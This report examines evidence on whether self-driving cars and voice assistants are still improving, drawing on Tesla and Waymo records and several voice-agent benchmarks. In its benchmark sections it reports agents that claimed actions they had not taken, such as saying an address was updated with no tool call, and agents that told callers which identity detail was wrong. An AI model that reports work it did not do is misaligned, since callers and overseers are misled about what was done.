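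The "collapse" in Roth's title refers to a drop in the tracker's figure for city miles per critical takeover in late 2025. The first release of version 14 went only to early-access users, and the tracker showed 9,300 miles. When Tesla sent the next release to far more cars, the figure fell sharply, and the software appeared to have become much worse.

Roth tested that explanation and rejected it. The share of drives without a critical takeover had barely changed. Among the 17 volunteers who had recorded critical takeovers on both version 13 and version 14, 12 did better on version 14. Excluding people who had driven less than 50 miles made almost no difference, so inexperienced new users weren't the cause. Most likely, the 9,300 figure came from too few drives to be reliable.

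That could happen when there are very few takeovers to count. Suppose volunteers drove 9,300 miles and took over once. A second takeover would have halved the miles per takeover. With only one, the 95% range for the true value runs from about 1,700 miles to 370,000. The same problem now affects the whole tracker, because 76% of the volunteers' version 14 records contain no critical takeover. As the software improves and takeovers become rarer, volunteers have to drive more miles to measure the rate equally well.

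Version 15 will probably produce another spike. Tesla began sending it to early-access users in November 2026 and said it had cut critical interventions 25-fold, but Nedelea noted in *Tesla FSD V15 Makes Your Drive Look Like Grand Theft Auto* that Tesla didn't give the starting figure. Multiplying the tracker's 1,950 miles by 25 gives about 49,000, but this is an estimate rather than a measurement, as is the similar figure from the news site Electrek that Faisal (2026) reports in *Tesla Rolls Out FSD v15 With a 25x Safety Claim*.

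### Why takeover counts mislead

The measured improvement depends heavily on the type of road. Fortune (2025) reported that in January 2025 Elon Musk praised tracker data showing that version 13.2 could go 724 highway miles between critical interventions, more than eight times the 85 miles for the version 12.5 builds. In Roth's figures for all roads, the distance less than doubled from version 12 to version 13.

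A shift in where people drive can therefore look like a change in the software. If a system needs a critical takeover every 200 miles in the city and every 1,000 on the highway, someone who drives half their miles in the city will average 333 miles between takeovers, while someone who drives a tenth of their miles there will average 714. Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, calculated from Tesla's safety reports that the share of FSD miles driven off the highway rose from 36% to 42% in about a year. With no change in the software, this shift towards harder roads would reduce the average distance between takeovers.

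Drivers also choose when to switch the system on. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of safety evidence for European regulators, acknowledges that its fleet data on crash rates don't control for weather, traffic, time of day or difficult situations such as construction zones, all of which could influence that choice. The same limitation applies to data on takeovers. If owners never use FSD in heavy rain, its failures in heavy rain won't appear in the data.

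A takeover also depends on the driver's guess about what was going to happen, and nobody finds out whether the guess was right. A nervous owner brakes as soon as the car seems late to slow down, while a more trusting one waits another second and has nothing to log. Roth divides Tesla's figure of one major crash per 5.3 million supervised miles by the tracker's 1,950 miles per critical takeover and gets about 2,700 critical takeovers for every major crash. Drivers may have prevented many crashes by taking over, but the ratio doesn't show how many, so we can't conclude from it that nearly all the takeovers were unnecessary.

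Finally, Nuro's 646 miles and Tesla's 1,950 can't be compared directly, because companies and volunteers count different things. Nuro's professional test drivers had to report every disengagement that met the state's definition, while Tesla's volunteers decide which of their disengagements were critical.

These problems make small changes in the tracker almost meaningless. But a rise from 128 miles to more than 1,000 is probably too large to come from drivers' habits alone, so FSD has almost certainly improved, although nobody can say exactly how much.

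The improvement wasn't steady. The figure only went from 208 to 209 between versions 11.4.4 and 12.6.4, although Tesla had rewritten the software in between. This plateau ended with version 13. Owners also saw little progress in the year before version 14. Electrek reported that Tesla had gone a year without a significant FSD update for customers while it concentrated on its robotaxis, so this pause doesn't show that the technology had stopped improving.

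### Remote assistance

A driverless taxi has nobody aboard to take over. If its software can't resolve a situation, the car can contact staff at a remote centre. California's rules distinguish two kinds of remote help. A remote assistant gives the car information or advice, sets it a new goal, or alerts it that it needs to stop safely, but the software still drives. A remote driver steers, brakes or accelerates the car from a distance in real time.

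Suppose a driverless taxi is waiting behind a lorry that is unloading. A remote assistant might confirm that the lorry is parked, and the car would then plan and drive its own route around it, whereas a remote driver would steer the car around the lorry.

How often self-driving cars request advice from assistants is mostly unknown, and California's new reports won't show it. The reports count a stopped car as immobilised only if somebody has to fetch it or drive it, so they will omit cars that set off again after receiving advice.

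The best-documented case is a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, which knocked out traffic lights. According to the California State Assembly, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more. City dispatchers called the company 31 times to get cars moved, and once waited on hold for 53 minutes. The cars eventually finished their trips, and Waymo has since updated its software to handle blackouts better. The 1,593 figure is for stops, not requests for help, but the incident shows a weakness of relying on remote staff, which is that hundreds of cars can get stuck at once for the same reason, just when the phone lines are busiest.

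Tesla's staff sometimes drive its robotaxis remotely. Motorhead, a critic of the company, found five federal reports of Tesla robotaxis crashing while a remote operator was driving. In four of them, the car had stopped or couldn't continue by itself before the operator took control. Motorhead found no mention of remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. Crash reports cover only trips with crashes, so they can't show how often Tesla's operators drive remotely or prove that the other companies' staff never do.

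Whether such a car is autonomous depends on how the word is defined. Under the SAE standard, a Level 4 system must be able to stop safely without a person's help. A taxi that pulls over safely and waits for advice meets that requirement, and Motorhead accepts that even Tesla's remote driving doesn't rule out Level 4. Bryan Reimer, the MIT researcher, takes a stricter view. In *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, he told Sataua (2026) that "it is not autonomous driving" because so many people work behind the scenes. He prefers "highly automated".

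Reimer's objection matters more for judging progress than for assigning an automation level. A fleet that needs one assistant for every three cars is much less advanced than one that needs one for every hundred, even if both are Level 4 and crash equally rarely.

### Waymo's year on the freeway

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in California in November 2025, after years of driving autonomously on freeways. Until then, its passengers travelled on city streets, even when a freeway would have been much quicker.

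The service lasted about six months. In May 2026, after cars drove into construction zones, Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide and began a recall. In the United States, a recall is a formal notice to NHTSA that a vehicle has a safety defect, with a plan to fix it. For driverless cars, the fix is often a software update. The nature of the defect is more informative than the number of recalls, since a recall can cover a whole fleet or, as in one case involving the Chinese company Pony.ai, just three cars. According to Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Waymo's recall report, filed in June, described more than a dozen cases of cars entering closed freeway work zones.

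Waymo made changes and gradually resumed the rides from late July. On 5 November, three of its cars drove into an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass California Highway Patrol cars that were running a traffic break on Interstate 280. In a traffic break, police cars slow all the lanes behind them, usually by weaving from side to side, to clear the road ahead. Footage showed an officer swerving in front of the Waymo to slow it down.

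On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from driverless operation on California's freeways, calling it "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order, made public on 17 November, applied only in California, but Waymo stopped freeway rides everywhere. According to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, this affected five of the 13 areas where the company operated. Waymo said the Burlingame incident involved no injuries or collisions. It kept its taxis running on city streets and continued testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

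On 21 November, Chen (2026) reported further recalls in *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis After They Drove Into Closed Freeway Lanes*. To get back on California's freeways, Waymo must show the DMV that its cars can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. The DMV hasn't said how long that might take.

The ban also reflects a change in the DMV's powers. Before April 2026, its only formal penalty was to suspend or revoke a company's permit. When Cruise's cars were blocking emergency vehicles in 2023, the DMV had to negotiate a voluntary cut in the fleet. It can now restrict a company's cars on a single type of road. A regulator with milder penalties will probably use them more often, so a rise in restrictions wouldn't by itself mean that the cars were getting worse.

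### Why construction zones and traffic breaks are hard

On an ordinary stretch of freeway, the lane markings, the map and the movement of other cars all indicate the same path. In a construction zone they can conflict. The painted lane may run straight into the closure while cones direct traffic out of that lane, and the layout can change overnight. An empty lane, normally a sign that the way is clear, may be closed because people are working in it.

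Traffic breaks are another exception to ordinary driving rules. It is often sensible to overtake a slow vehicle that is wandering between lanes when there is room, but drivers must stay behind a patrol car that does this to hold traffic back, even though the road ahead is open. Most human drivers understand this the first time they see it because they can guess what the officer wants. Software must either be able to infer the same thing or have been trained on examples, which may be few because traffic breaks are rare.

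Stopping to wait for help is more dangerous on a freeway than on a city street. In the city, a self-driving car that can't handle a situation can stop and wait for remote advice, usually at little risk. At 65 mph, the car covers 29 metres every second, so it travels nearly 300 metres if a remote assistant takes ten seconds to answer. Stopping in a live freeway lane to wait for the answer could itself cause a crash.

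The DMV said Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones after the July return despite the changes, so the fix was incomplete. But we can't tell whether it helped, because nobody has published how many work zones the cars passed correctly before and after it. There were a dozen incursions in the six months before May. At that rate, there would be about seven in the three and a half months after the return, if the cars drove as far on freeways each month as before. Public accounts describe only one in detail, and the true number could be one, seven or more.

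The three Waymos that entered the closure were running the same software, so they may have repeated a single mistake, whereas three human drivers would have made separate ones, though perhaps by following each other. A shared mistake is more worrying because every car in the fleet could repeat it, but one good correction could also fix them all.

### How both records can be true

Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but California considers them too dangerous for its freeways. These facts are consistent because the crash figures average harm per mile over every kind of situation the cars meet. The DMV was judging one rare kind of situation in which the cars had failed repeatedly, though no one had yet been hurt.

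The two records hardly cover the same roads, because the human benchmark excludes freeways. A good record at city junctions is very weak evidence of how well a self-driving car handles closed freeway lanes at 65 mph.

Rare failures also barely affect an average. If a dozen of the incursions in the June recall report had each injured someone, Waymo would have had 195 injury crashes instead of 183, against about 1,024 expected for human drivers. Its advantage would have fallen from 82% to 81%. The effect would have been much larger if all 12 injuries had been serious, as they might be where people are working on foot. Waymo would then have had 15 crashes causing serious injury or death instead of three, and its advantage on that measure would have fallen from 95% to 74%. The DMV had good reason to act without waiting for the crash statistics.

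Human drivers also enter closed lanes, sometimes while drunk or looking at their phones. None of the reports on Waymo gives a rate for human drivers, so it is hard to tell whether people do this less often than Waymo's cars. The case for the ban doesn't depend on that comparison, because Waymo had already told regulators about the defect and tried to correct it.

The freeway record is the more discouraging of the two on the question of a plateau. Waymo added freeways to its operating domain in November 2025 but had lost them by November 2026, so it has made no net progress there. The setback reflects the technology and not only its deployment, because Waymo had the cars, the customers and, until that month, the permit, but its software wasn't reliable enough.

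One year with two interruptions is too short to establish a plateau. That would take a measure such as incursions per thousand work zones, recorded before and after each software update, and California's new reports don't have to include one. A car that drives through a closure without hitting anything or getting stuck wouldn't count as a collision or an immobilisation. The DMV might still hear about it from a police officer who saw it, because officers have been able to issue notices of noncompliance to driverless car companies since July 2026, but there may be no officer at an unattended closure in the middle of the night.

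## Controlled tests of voice assistants

Driving records depend on the roads and weather the cars happened to meet. In a controlled test, a researcher gives every assistant the same requests under the same conditions and marks the results by a fixed rule, so a higher score is much more likely to mean a better assistant. The results still depend on which requests the researcher chooses, and those have changed a lot since 2017, from questions to answer to tasks to carry out.

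### Question-answering tests

Loup Ventures, an American investment firm, ran the best-known test of command-based assistants from 2017 to 2019. It gave each assistant 800 questions and requests covering local information, shopping, navigation, general knowledge and simple commands such as setting a reminder. It recorded whether the assistant understood the words and whether it responded correctly.

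| Correct responses | 2017 | 2018 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Assistant | 75% | 86% | 93% |
| Siri | 66% | 79% | 83% |
| Alexa | Not tested | 61% | 80% |

None of the three assistants had stalled by this measure. By 2019 they understood nearly every request, so most remaining failures came from how the software handled the words. The comparison between years is approximate because the firm revised its questions, and the series ended too early to show whether Siri and Alexa later plateaued.

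Later tests of language-model assistants focused on wrong answers. In February 2025, the BBC published the results of a test in which it asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 100 questions about the news. These are mostly text chatbots rather than voice assistants. BBC journalists found significant problems in 51% of the answers. That October, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union, an association of public broadcasters, published a larger study, *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, in which journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries found at least one significant problem in 45% of answers.

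The 45% includes faults other than inaccuracy. Poor sourcing was the most common, affecting 31% of answers, while 20% had major problems of accuracy. The 45% also can't be compared with the earlier 51%, because most of the new raters worked for other broadcasters and in other languages. A fairer comparison uses only the BBC's own ratings, in which the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37%. That suggests real improvement within about half a year, although the questions had changed too. The newer results are for the assistants of mid-2025, and the companies have replaced their models several times since.

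### From answers to tasks

Tests of voice agents (systems that converse by speech and carry out tasks with software tools) have to check what the agent did as well as what it said. A good answer is enough when someone asks when the library opens, but if they ask a shop to exchange a jigsaw puzzle, the exchange also has to happen. OpenAI warns developers in its guide to such testing that a natural-sounding confirmation doesn't prove the agent took the right actions.

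*Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (Negi, Rawat and Jain, 2026) reviewed 91 works on evaluation published up to October 2026 and found that only 13 verified the agent's actions or the resulting state of the outside system. The rest measured things like speech quality, reply speed or whether the agent interrupted people.

The most useful test for judging progress is τ-Voice, because it takes 278 customer-service tasks from an existing test of text agents and has voice agents do them over a simulated phone call. The tasks, rules and tools are the same, so the two sets of scores are directly comparable. Sierra, a company that sells AI customer-service agents, built it with a researcher at Princeton. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, describe how a call works:

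1. A language model plays the caller. It knows why it is calling and has details such as a name and an order number, and it writes what the caller says next.
2. A speech synthesiser reads the words in one of seven voices, and other software adds telephone compression and, in the harder condition, noise.
3. The agent listens, speaks and uses tools such as one that changes an order. The call runs in slices of a fifth of a second, so both sides can talk at once.
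4. After the call, a program compares the company's database with the correct final state. The agent passes only if they match and it told the caller whatever the task required.

The tasks involve a shop (114), a telecoms company (114) and an airline (50). In the clean condition, callers have American accents and no background noise, and they never interrupt. In the realistic condition, callers have a range of accents, cough, talk over the agent and say "hold on" to somebody else in the room, while there is traffic or chatter in the background and parts of the audio drop out.

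The scores are pass@1, the share of tasks solved in one attempt. The voice columns give clean audio first and realistic audio second.

| Tasks | GPT-5, text | GPT-4.1, text | Google, voice | OpenAI, voice | xAI, voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 85% | 54% | 31% / 26% | 49% / 35% | 51% / 38% |
| Shop | 81% | 76% | 45% / 30% | 71% / 45% | 48% / 39% |
| Airline | 83% | 53% | 28% / 30% | 48% / 40% | 46% / 36% |
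| Telecoms | 90% | 34% | 20% / 18% | 28% / 21% | 58% / 40% |

The voice agents dated from December 2025 to February 2026. Even the best one solved fewer than half as many tasks with realistic audio as GPT-5 solved with text.

### Why speaking in real time costs so much

Mishearing accounts for only part of the gap. Two people examined 43 failed calls with clean audio, all on tasks that text models could solve. They attributed 13 failures to the agent's reasoning, ten to its transcription, and nine to mistakes by the simulated caller. In the remaining 11, the agent mostly made something up or ran out of time. One agent told the caller "I've updated your shipping address" without having used any tool.

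If the caller's mistakes were equally common in all the failures, and the agent would have succeeded every time without them, the best clean score would rise from 51% to about 61%, still far below 85%.

Transcription errors are especially harmful in these calls because the agent usually has to confirm the caller's identity first. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out letter by letter. When identification failed, the agent couldn't look up the order or complete any later step.

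Speech recognition reduces task completion much less when no caller is waiting for a reply. In *Talk2Agent* (Chiba, Sun and colleagues, 2026), people read aloud instructions for agents that operate a computer screen. The main agent tested completed 62% of the tasks from written instructions and 55% to 59% from speech, depending on the recogniser. It received the whole instruction at once and could take as long as it needed.

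The larger disadvantage for voice agents is probably that they have less time to reason. GPT-5 is a reasoning model, so it writes out private working before it replies. A customer reading a text chat may not mind waiting, but on the phone a few seconds of silence sounds like a dropped call. The voice agents in τ-Voice typically reacted in about one second. GPT-4.1, which doesn't reason privately, scored 54% by text, only three points more than the best voice agent in clean audio.

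We can use those scores to break down the gap. The score drops 31 points from GPT-5 to GPT-4.1, another three from GPT-4.1 to the best voice agent in clean audio, and about 13 more with realistic audio. So about two-thirds of the gap could come from the lack of reasoning. This is only a rough guide because the models come from different companies and differ in other ways.

A later OpenAI voice model, GPT-Realtime-2, lets developers choose how much it reasons. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders*, a DeepLearning.AI article, reports that the model answered 71.8% of spoken reasoning questions correctly at the lowest setting and 96.6% at a high one, while the wait for audio rose from 1.12 seconds to 2.33. The delay may have shrunk since. The *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard*, which the testing company Artificial Analysis updates continually, lists 1.14 seconds for the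 high setting as of December 2026.

The effect of realistic audio differed between companies. Ray and colleagues added one difficulty at a time to the 114 shop tasks. Accents alone cut xAI's score from 48% to 30% but barely affected Google's. Interruptions and other turn-taking problems cut OpenAI's score from 71% to 57%, while xAI's rose by four points, probably by chance. The accents came from a speech synthesiser, so results might differ for people who have those accents.

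In real conversation, an agent must also ignore sounds that aren't meant for it. OpenAI's agent answered everything promptly, but it ignored coughs, "mm-hmm" and remarks to other people only 6% of the time. xAI's agent was better at ignoring them but interrupted the caller 84 times per 100 turns.

### How far scores have risen on the same tasks

*𝜏-voice*, Sierra's own account of the test, attributes the first score of 30% to an OpenAI model from August 2025 and a score of 67% to an xAI model from April 2026. The public leaderboard has since added newer systems, which Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) list in their comparison in *Jarvis*. All these scores are for realistic audio, and the average weights the three kinds of task equally.

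| Voice agent | Released | Shop | Airline | Telecoms | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime 1.0 | August 2025 | 36% | 36% | 19% | 30% |
| Grok Voice Fast 1.0 | December 2025 | 39% | 36% | 40% | 38% |
| GPT-Realtime 1.5 | February 2026 | 45% | 40% | 21% | 35% |
| Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 | April 2026 | 62% | 66% | 74% | 67% |
| GPT-Realtime 2 | May 2026 | 47% | 58% | 22% | 42% |
| GPT-Live-1 with GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 79% | 82% | 84% | 82% |

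The best score rose from 30% to 82% in 13 months. The big jump in April came from a version of Grok that reasons before it speaks, which scored 29 points higher than its predecessor. That gain is close to the 31-point gap between the two text models, which supports the idea that too little thinking time was the main obstacle.

GPT-Live-1 divides the work between two models. One listens and talks continuously and passes hard requests to a text model such as GPT-6 Astra, which reasons and uses tools in the background. OpenAI's *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026) explains that the conversation can continue in the meantime. For example, a caller might give a reason for returning a jigsaw while the background model looks up the order.

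The software connecting the talking model and the background model can greatly affect how many tasks a voice assistant completes. When Wang and colleagues replaced the program that passed requests between the two models, but kept the models themselves the same, the number of τ-Voice tasks solved rose from 29 to 192 out of 278. With a different talking model, the same change raised it only from 29 to 38, so better coordination doesn't always lead to a large improvement.

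OpenAI's three GPT-Realtime models solved 22, 24 and 25 of the 114 telecoms tasks over about nine months, a difference well within chance. In the same period, xAI nearly doubled its score, and OpenAI's score then jumped to 84% when it changed the design. Before that jump, someone following only the GPT-Realtime models on telecoms tasks could reasonably have decided that voice agents had stopped improving.

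There are two good reasons to doubt that agents improved as much as their scores did. Artificial Analysis notes that GPT-Live-1 runs with different settings from other agents, including extra instructions to leave the reasoning to the background model and a differently configured caller. The tasks are also public, so companies can tune their agents to them, and models may have seen them in training.

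A newer version of the test, τ-Voice 2.0, reduces the first doubt. On the Artificial Analysis leaderboard for this version, OpenAI's August 2025 model scores 30% and the current leader, Phonic 1.1, scores 83%. Both used the standard settings, so the rise doesn't depend on special treatment for GPT-Live-1. With Astra, GPT-Live-1 scores 75% on the same leaderboard.

Tuning is harder to rule out, but tests with new tasks give some idea of its size.

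### Harder tasks and agents already on sale

Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues (2026) wrote their own tasks for *DUPLEXWORLD*. Five of the six settings are phone lines for banking, insurance, travel, healthcare and logistics, where callers have already failed to solve their problem through self-service. The company's rules aren't in the agent's instructions, so it has to recognise when to look them up. In the sixth setting, the agent guides a pedestrian through a city by voice. It has a map and the walker's rough position, but it has to work out which way the walker is facing. The walker may also reach the next corner before the agent finishes speaking.

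The results, published in August 2026, cover 3,825 conversations with five commercial systems. Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0 had the best pass@1, at 0.49, followed by GPT-Realtime-2.1 at 0.43. Grok had scored 67% on τ-Voice, but Bhosale and colleagues deliberately made their tasks harder for newer agents, so its lower score here doesn't mean that it got worse.

Grok's lead over OpenAI's realtime models also shrank, from 25 points on τ-Voice to six on DuplexWorld. That could mean xAI had tuned Grok to tasks like those in τ-Voice. But DuplexWorld tested a newer version of OpenAI's model, 2.1 instead of 2, so at least some of the change may be due to OpenAI's improvement. GPT-Live-1 became available to developers only after DuplexWorld appeared, so 0.49 doesn't represent the best agents of December 2026.

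*VAmoS Bench* (Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues, 2026) tests the kind of agent a business can buy or assemble today. Each of the 11 agents played Riley, who answers the phone for a fictional bank's credit-card customers and can freeze, cancel, activate or replace a card. Each agent went through 100 scenarios three times, for 3,300 calls in all. About a third of the scenarios put Riley under pressure, for example from a caller who wants a new card without the required freeze on the old one.

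Completion ranged from 43% to 71%, and 63% of all calls succeeded. Only 55 calls failed to connect, so most failures happened in conversation or while the agent was using its tools.

A language model graded each call using the full record of what both sides said and what the tools did. An agent failed if it said "your card is frozen" without freezing it, or if it froze the right card but gave away private information. The agents were good at refusing callers who couldn't prove their identity, but they often told those callers which detail was wrong, which would help a fraudster try again.

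The best performer, built with the Pipecat framework, used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, inexpensive model from 2025. Meyer and colleagues chose that model for several of the agents so they could compare the surrounding software. The results are therefore useful for choosing between products but are weak evidence of the best that voice agents could do in July 2026. If real businesses also choose cheap models, their callers will experience a deployment gap.

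### When people make the calls

All these callers were simulated. *Announcing the Speech Agent Arena* (Artificial Analysis, August 2026) reported results from paid human participants, who talked to two unnamed models in turn and said which they preferred. In 15 scenarios, the participants asked the models to carry out a task, such as ordering a takeaway.

The highest success rate was 94.7%, for Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0. OpenAI's model from August 2025 reached 89.4%, although it had solved only 30% of the τ-Voice tasks. The scenarios were probably much easier than τ-Voice's, and Artificial Analysis left out conversations in which the participant departed from the assigned task. Because both the callers and the tasks differed, we can't tell whether real callers are easier for agents to handle than simulated ones.

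After a year of development, the success rate rose only five points, because the older model had little room to improve. But the failure rate halved, from 10.6% to 5.3%. Some of that drop could be chance, since the older model's true success rate may be anywhere from 85% to 93%.

The participants' favourite was a fast version of Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, which completed only 74.6% of its tasks. People tended to prefer models that replied quickly and sounded natural. Some conversations sounded successful even though the final action had failed, so a participant could be pleased with an agent that hadn't ordered the food. Preference ratings alone would therefore have been a poor guide to how well these models completed tasks.

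### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

The calculation for the five-step errand also applies to separate commands given over a day. If someone gives an assistant ten commands a day, and each succeeds 95% of the time independently of the others, about 40% of days, or roughly 12 a month, include at least one failure (1 − 0.95¹⁰). At a 99% success rate, the figure is about 10%, or roughly three days a month.

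The same calculation may explain why people didn't notice the old assistants improving. Siri's score in the Loup Ventures tests rose from 66% to 83%, but for someone who asked ten such questions every day, the share of days with at least one failure would have fallen only from 98% to 84%. Most people probably made easier requests than the test's, but the pattern is the same, with a much better assistant still failing nearly every day.

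Real failures aren't independent, which can raise or lower the result. If nine of the ten commands always work and the tenth fails half the time, the average success rate is still 95%, but half of all days contain a failure. If the assistant fails only when its servers are down, and they are down for one full day in 20, the average is again 95%, but every command fails on 5% of days and none fail on the rest.

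Researchers measure repeatability by running the same task several times. If an agent solves task i with probability pᵢ, then pass@1 is the average of pᵢ over all the tasks, and pass^k is the average of pᵢᵏ, the chance that all k attempts succeed. To estimate it from n runs with c successes, they count how many of the possible sets of k runs contain only successes:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over tasks

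Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. If an agent solves a task in four runs out of five, there are ten ways to choose three runs, and four of those ten choices contain only successes. Its pass^3 on that task is therefore 0.4, although its pass@1 is 0.8.

Cubing an agent's overall pass@1 doesn't reliably give its pass^3, because some tasks are harder than others. Two agents could both have a pass@1 of 50% but differ in pass^3. If one has a 50% chance of solving each task, its pass^3 is 0.5³, or 12.5%. If the other always solves the same half of the tasks and never the rest, its pass^3 is 50%, not the 12.5% that cubing would give.

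Most agents fall somewhere between these extremes. Grok's pass@1 of 49% on DuplexWorld is compatible with a pass^3 anywhere from 12% to 49%. The consistent agent is much easier to use because people can learn what it can't do and stop asking, whereas the erratic one may book Monday's taxi correctly and get Tuesday's wrong.

Consistency, as measured by pass^k, can also improve while pass@1 stays flat if an agent becomes dependable on some tasks but gets worse at others.

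### Limits of the tests

Simulated callers are in some ways easier to serve than real ones. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that theirs has a perfect memory and is more patient than a real person. A real caller might hang up after being asked three times to spell their name. The simulated caller also reads a transcript of what the agent says, so it never mishears. But simulated callers sometimes make mistakes that people wouldn't, so the scores could be too high or too low.

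Of the 21 tests in Negi and colleagues' survey that measured whether a task succeeded, only five used real human speech. One of them, *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026), used recordings of people hesitating and correcting themselves while making requests that needed several tools. The best of the six systems originally compared passed 60%, according to Wang and colleagues' table of results. The speech is natural, but a recording can't react to what the agent says, so the test doesn't cover live conversation.

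The tests also change too often to form long series. In June 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index that combined three measures, and GPT-Realtime-2 led it with 77.2%. The index now combines four, according to Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech Benchmarking Methodology*, and the same model scores 72.5. Because the index changed, the lower score does not show that the model became worse. τ-Voice appeared in March 2026 and already has a second version, so its record on fixed tasks covers models from little more than a year. That is long enough to show a steep rise but too short to show a plateau lasting several years.

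None of these newer tests includes Siri or Alexa, which is their biggest limitation for judging those assistants. To run τ-Voice, a tester has to give the agent a fictional company's rules and connect it to that company's database. Developers' interfaces allow this, but the assistant on a phone or kitchen speaker generally doesn't. DuplexWorld included an Amazon model, Nova 2 Sonic, but it is meant for developers, and its score isn't a score for Alexa+.

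Among products people use, ChatGPT's voice mode is the closest match to a system in these tests. GPT-Live has powered it since July, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026). However, versions of GPT-5.5 did the background reasoning at launch, while the 82% on τ-Voice came from pairing GPT-Live-1 with the newer GPT-6 Astra.

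## Reviews, complaints and usage figures for consumer assistants

The controlled tests leave out Siri and Alexa, so most of the evidence about the assistants people own comes from reviewers and owners who complain. Both groups use the finished product at home, with their own email and with relatives talking in the background. But they choose what to ask and what to write about, and few of them count the failures.

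### What works in Siri AI

David Pogue used the test version of Siri AI all summer, then gave Siri 125 requests in the week that Apple released iOS 27. The requests ranged from "What's my driver's license number?" to "What are people waiting on me for?" He concluded that the new Siri was far better than people think. Snell (2026), in *David Pogue tests Siri AI*, agreed that it works well, and took its failures as a sign that Apple needs to connect Siri to more apps, including Health.

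Pogue (2026), in *A Day in the Life of Siri AI*, followed the trial with a 24-hour log. Many of Siri's successes involved finding information he already had. It gave him his flight time while his hands were busy packing, and his loyalty number while a hotel clerk waited. It used his photos to identify the barbecue restaurant he had visited on his last trip to Austin. It also worked out the length of a drive with a stop on the way.

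In one failure in the log, Siri couldn't find a photo of Pogue with Tim Cook because Cook wasn't a named person in Pogue's photo library. In another, Pogue asked for the nearest food of any kind, and Siri sent him to a vending machine that was where the map showed it, but inside a locked government building.

Pogue picked a hectic day to show Siri's potential, so his log is good evidence of what Siri can do but weak evidence of how often it does it. Other people report the same strength. In *Siri Successes and Failures* (2026), the podcaster podfeet describes asking whether a past donation to a software maker had gone through. Siri found the thank-you email and a completed reminder within a second or two. Cult of Mac repeated the three biggest demonstrations from Apple's June presentation using the reviewer's own data, and nearly all of them worked. This was worth checking because Apple had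 previously promised a more personal Siri and then postponed it (TidBITS, *Apple Delays “More Personalized” Siri*, 2025).

Pixel Envy's *Siri Takes on Siri, Now Old Enough to Drive* describes trying a set of demonstration requests on Siri in 2018 and again on the June 2026 preview. The old Siri always had trouble with "near my office" in a request for a romantic Italian restaurant, while the new one handled it easily. The writer thought little had changed in the eight years between. Siri's score in the Loup Ventures tests rose slightly in the first of those years, but that could easily happen without any improvement on requests like this one.

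Even so, Siri AI is not a good sample of the best AI available. Viticci (2026), in *iOS and iPadOS 27*, considered its models worse than competitors' models and couldn't see it replacing ChatGPT for anything beyond simple factual questions. Its advantage was that Apple had built it into the phone, with access to the owner's data and apps. Sparks (2026), in *A Hopeful Word on the New Siri*, called it solid after a decade of letdowns, but far less powerful than Claude connected to other software.

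### Complaints about timers, lights and lists

The complaints are mostly about things Siri could already do. davep (2026), in *Siri is broken*, reported that setting timers and reminders on an Apple Watch, which he or she did every day, had been nearly instant. After the upgrade, most requests failed and the rest took about 20 seconds. Heer (2026), in *Siri A.I. Is the Real Deal*, was impressed by the new Siri but found that pausing some audio now took several seconds.

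podfeet is a particularly useful witness because the same person wrote a glowing review first. At the end of September, podfeet (2026), in *Siri AI Surprises and Delights … Most of the Time*, called Siri AI "really good". By the end of October, using it on long walks had become "very hit or miss". The command to open the garage door took five to ten seconds to go through. Siri usually set reminders without difficulty, but sometimes it insisted that podfeet unlock the phone first, for no reason podfeet could identify. A first review tends to try each thing once, and it takes weeks of the same garage door to notice that it opens late.

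In November, *Some iPhone Owners Say Siri AI Is Far From Intelligent Now* (Stinson, 2026) gathered complaints from Reddit. One shopper said Siri ticked items off a grocery list when asked, but missed some of the remaining items when reading them out, and gave the same incomplete answer every time the shopper tried again at home. Others said Siri failed to turn on lights, wouldn't read messages while the phone was locked, or didn't register commands in their accents. The complaint about accents is plausible, since accents also caused problems for one of the voice agents in τ-Voice.

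These problems have different causes. A locked phone that won't read out messages may be following a privacy rule, which a better language model wouldn't change. The grocery list problem looks like a software error. Some faults disappear quickly. podfeet reported that opening an old Siri conversation on a Mac sometimes launched unrelated windows, and that the problem was gone by version 27.2.

Owners who prefer the old assistant can restore it by turning Siri off in settings, turning it on again and choosing Siri Classic, according to Stinson. Apple still labels Siri AI a beta, and people have to switch it on themselves.

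That option would also allow a good experiment. A tester could give the same requests to Siri Classic and Siri AI on one phone and record how often each fails and how long it takes. This would show whether the new version is worse at timers and lights in general or only for the people who posted about it.

### Alexa+ from launch to mid-2026

Amazon began rolling out Alexa+ in March 2025. An early reviewer, Kevin Roose of The New York Times, found it too unreliable to recommend and "noticeably worse than the original Alexa at some basic tasks", according to 9to5Mac's *Amazon's rocky Alexa+ launch might justify Apple's slow pace with next-gen Siri*. In one case, Alexa+ did not respond to requests to cancel an alarm.

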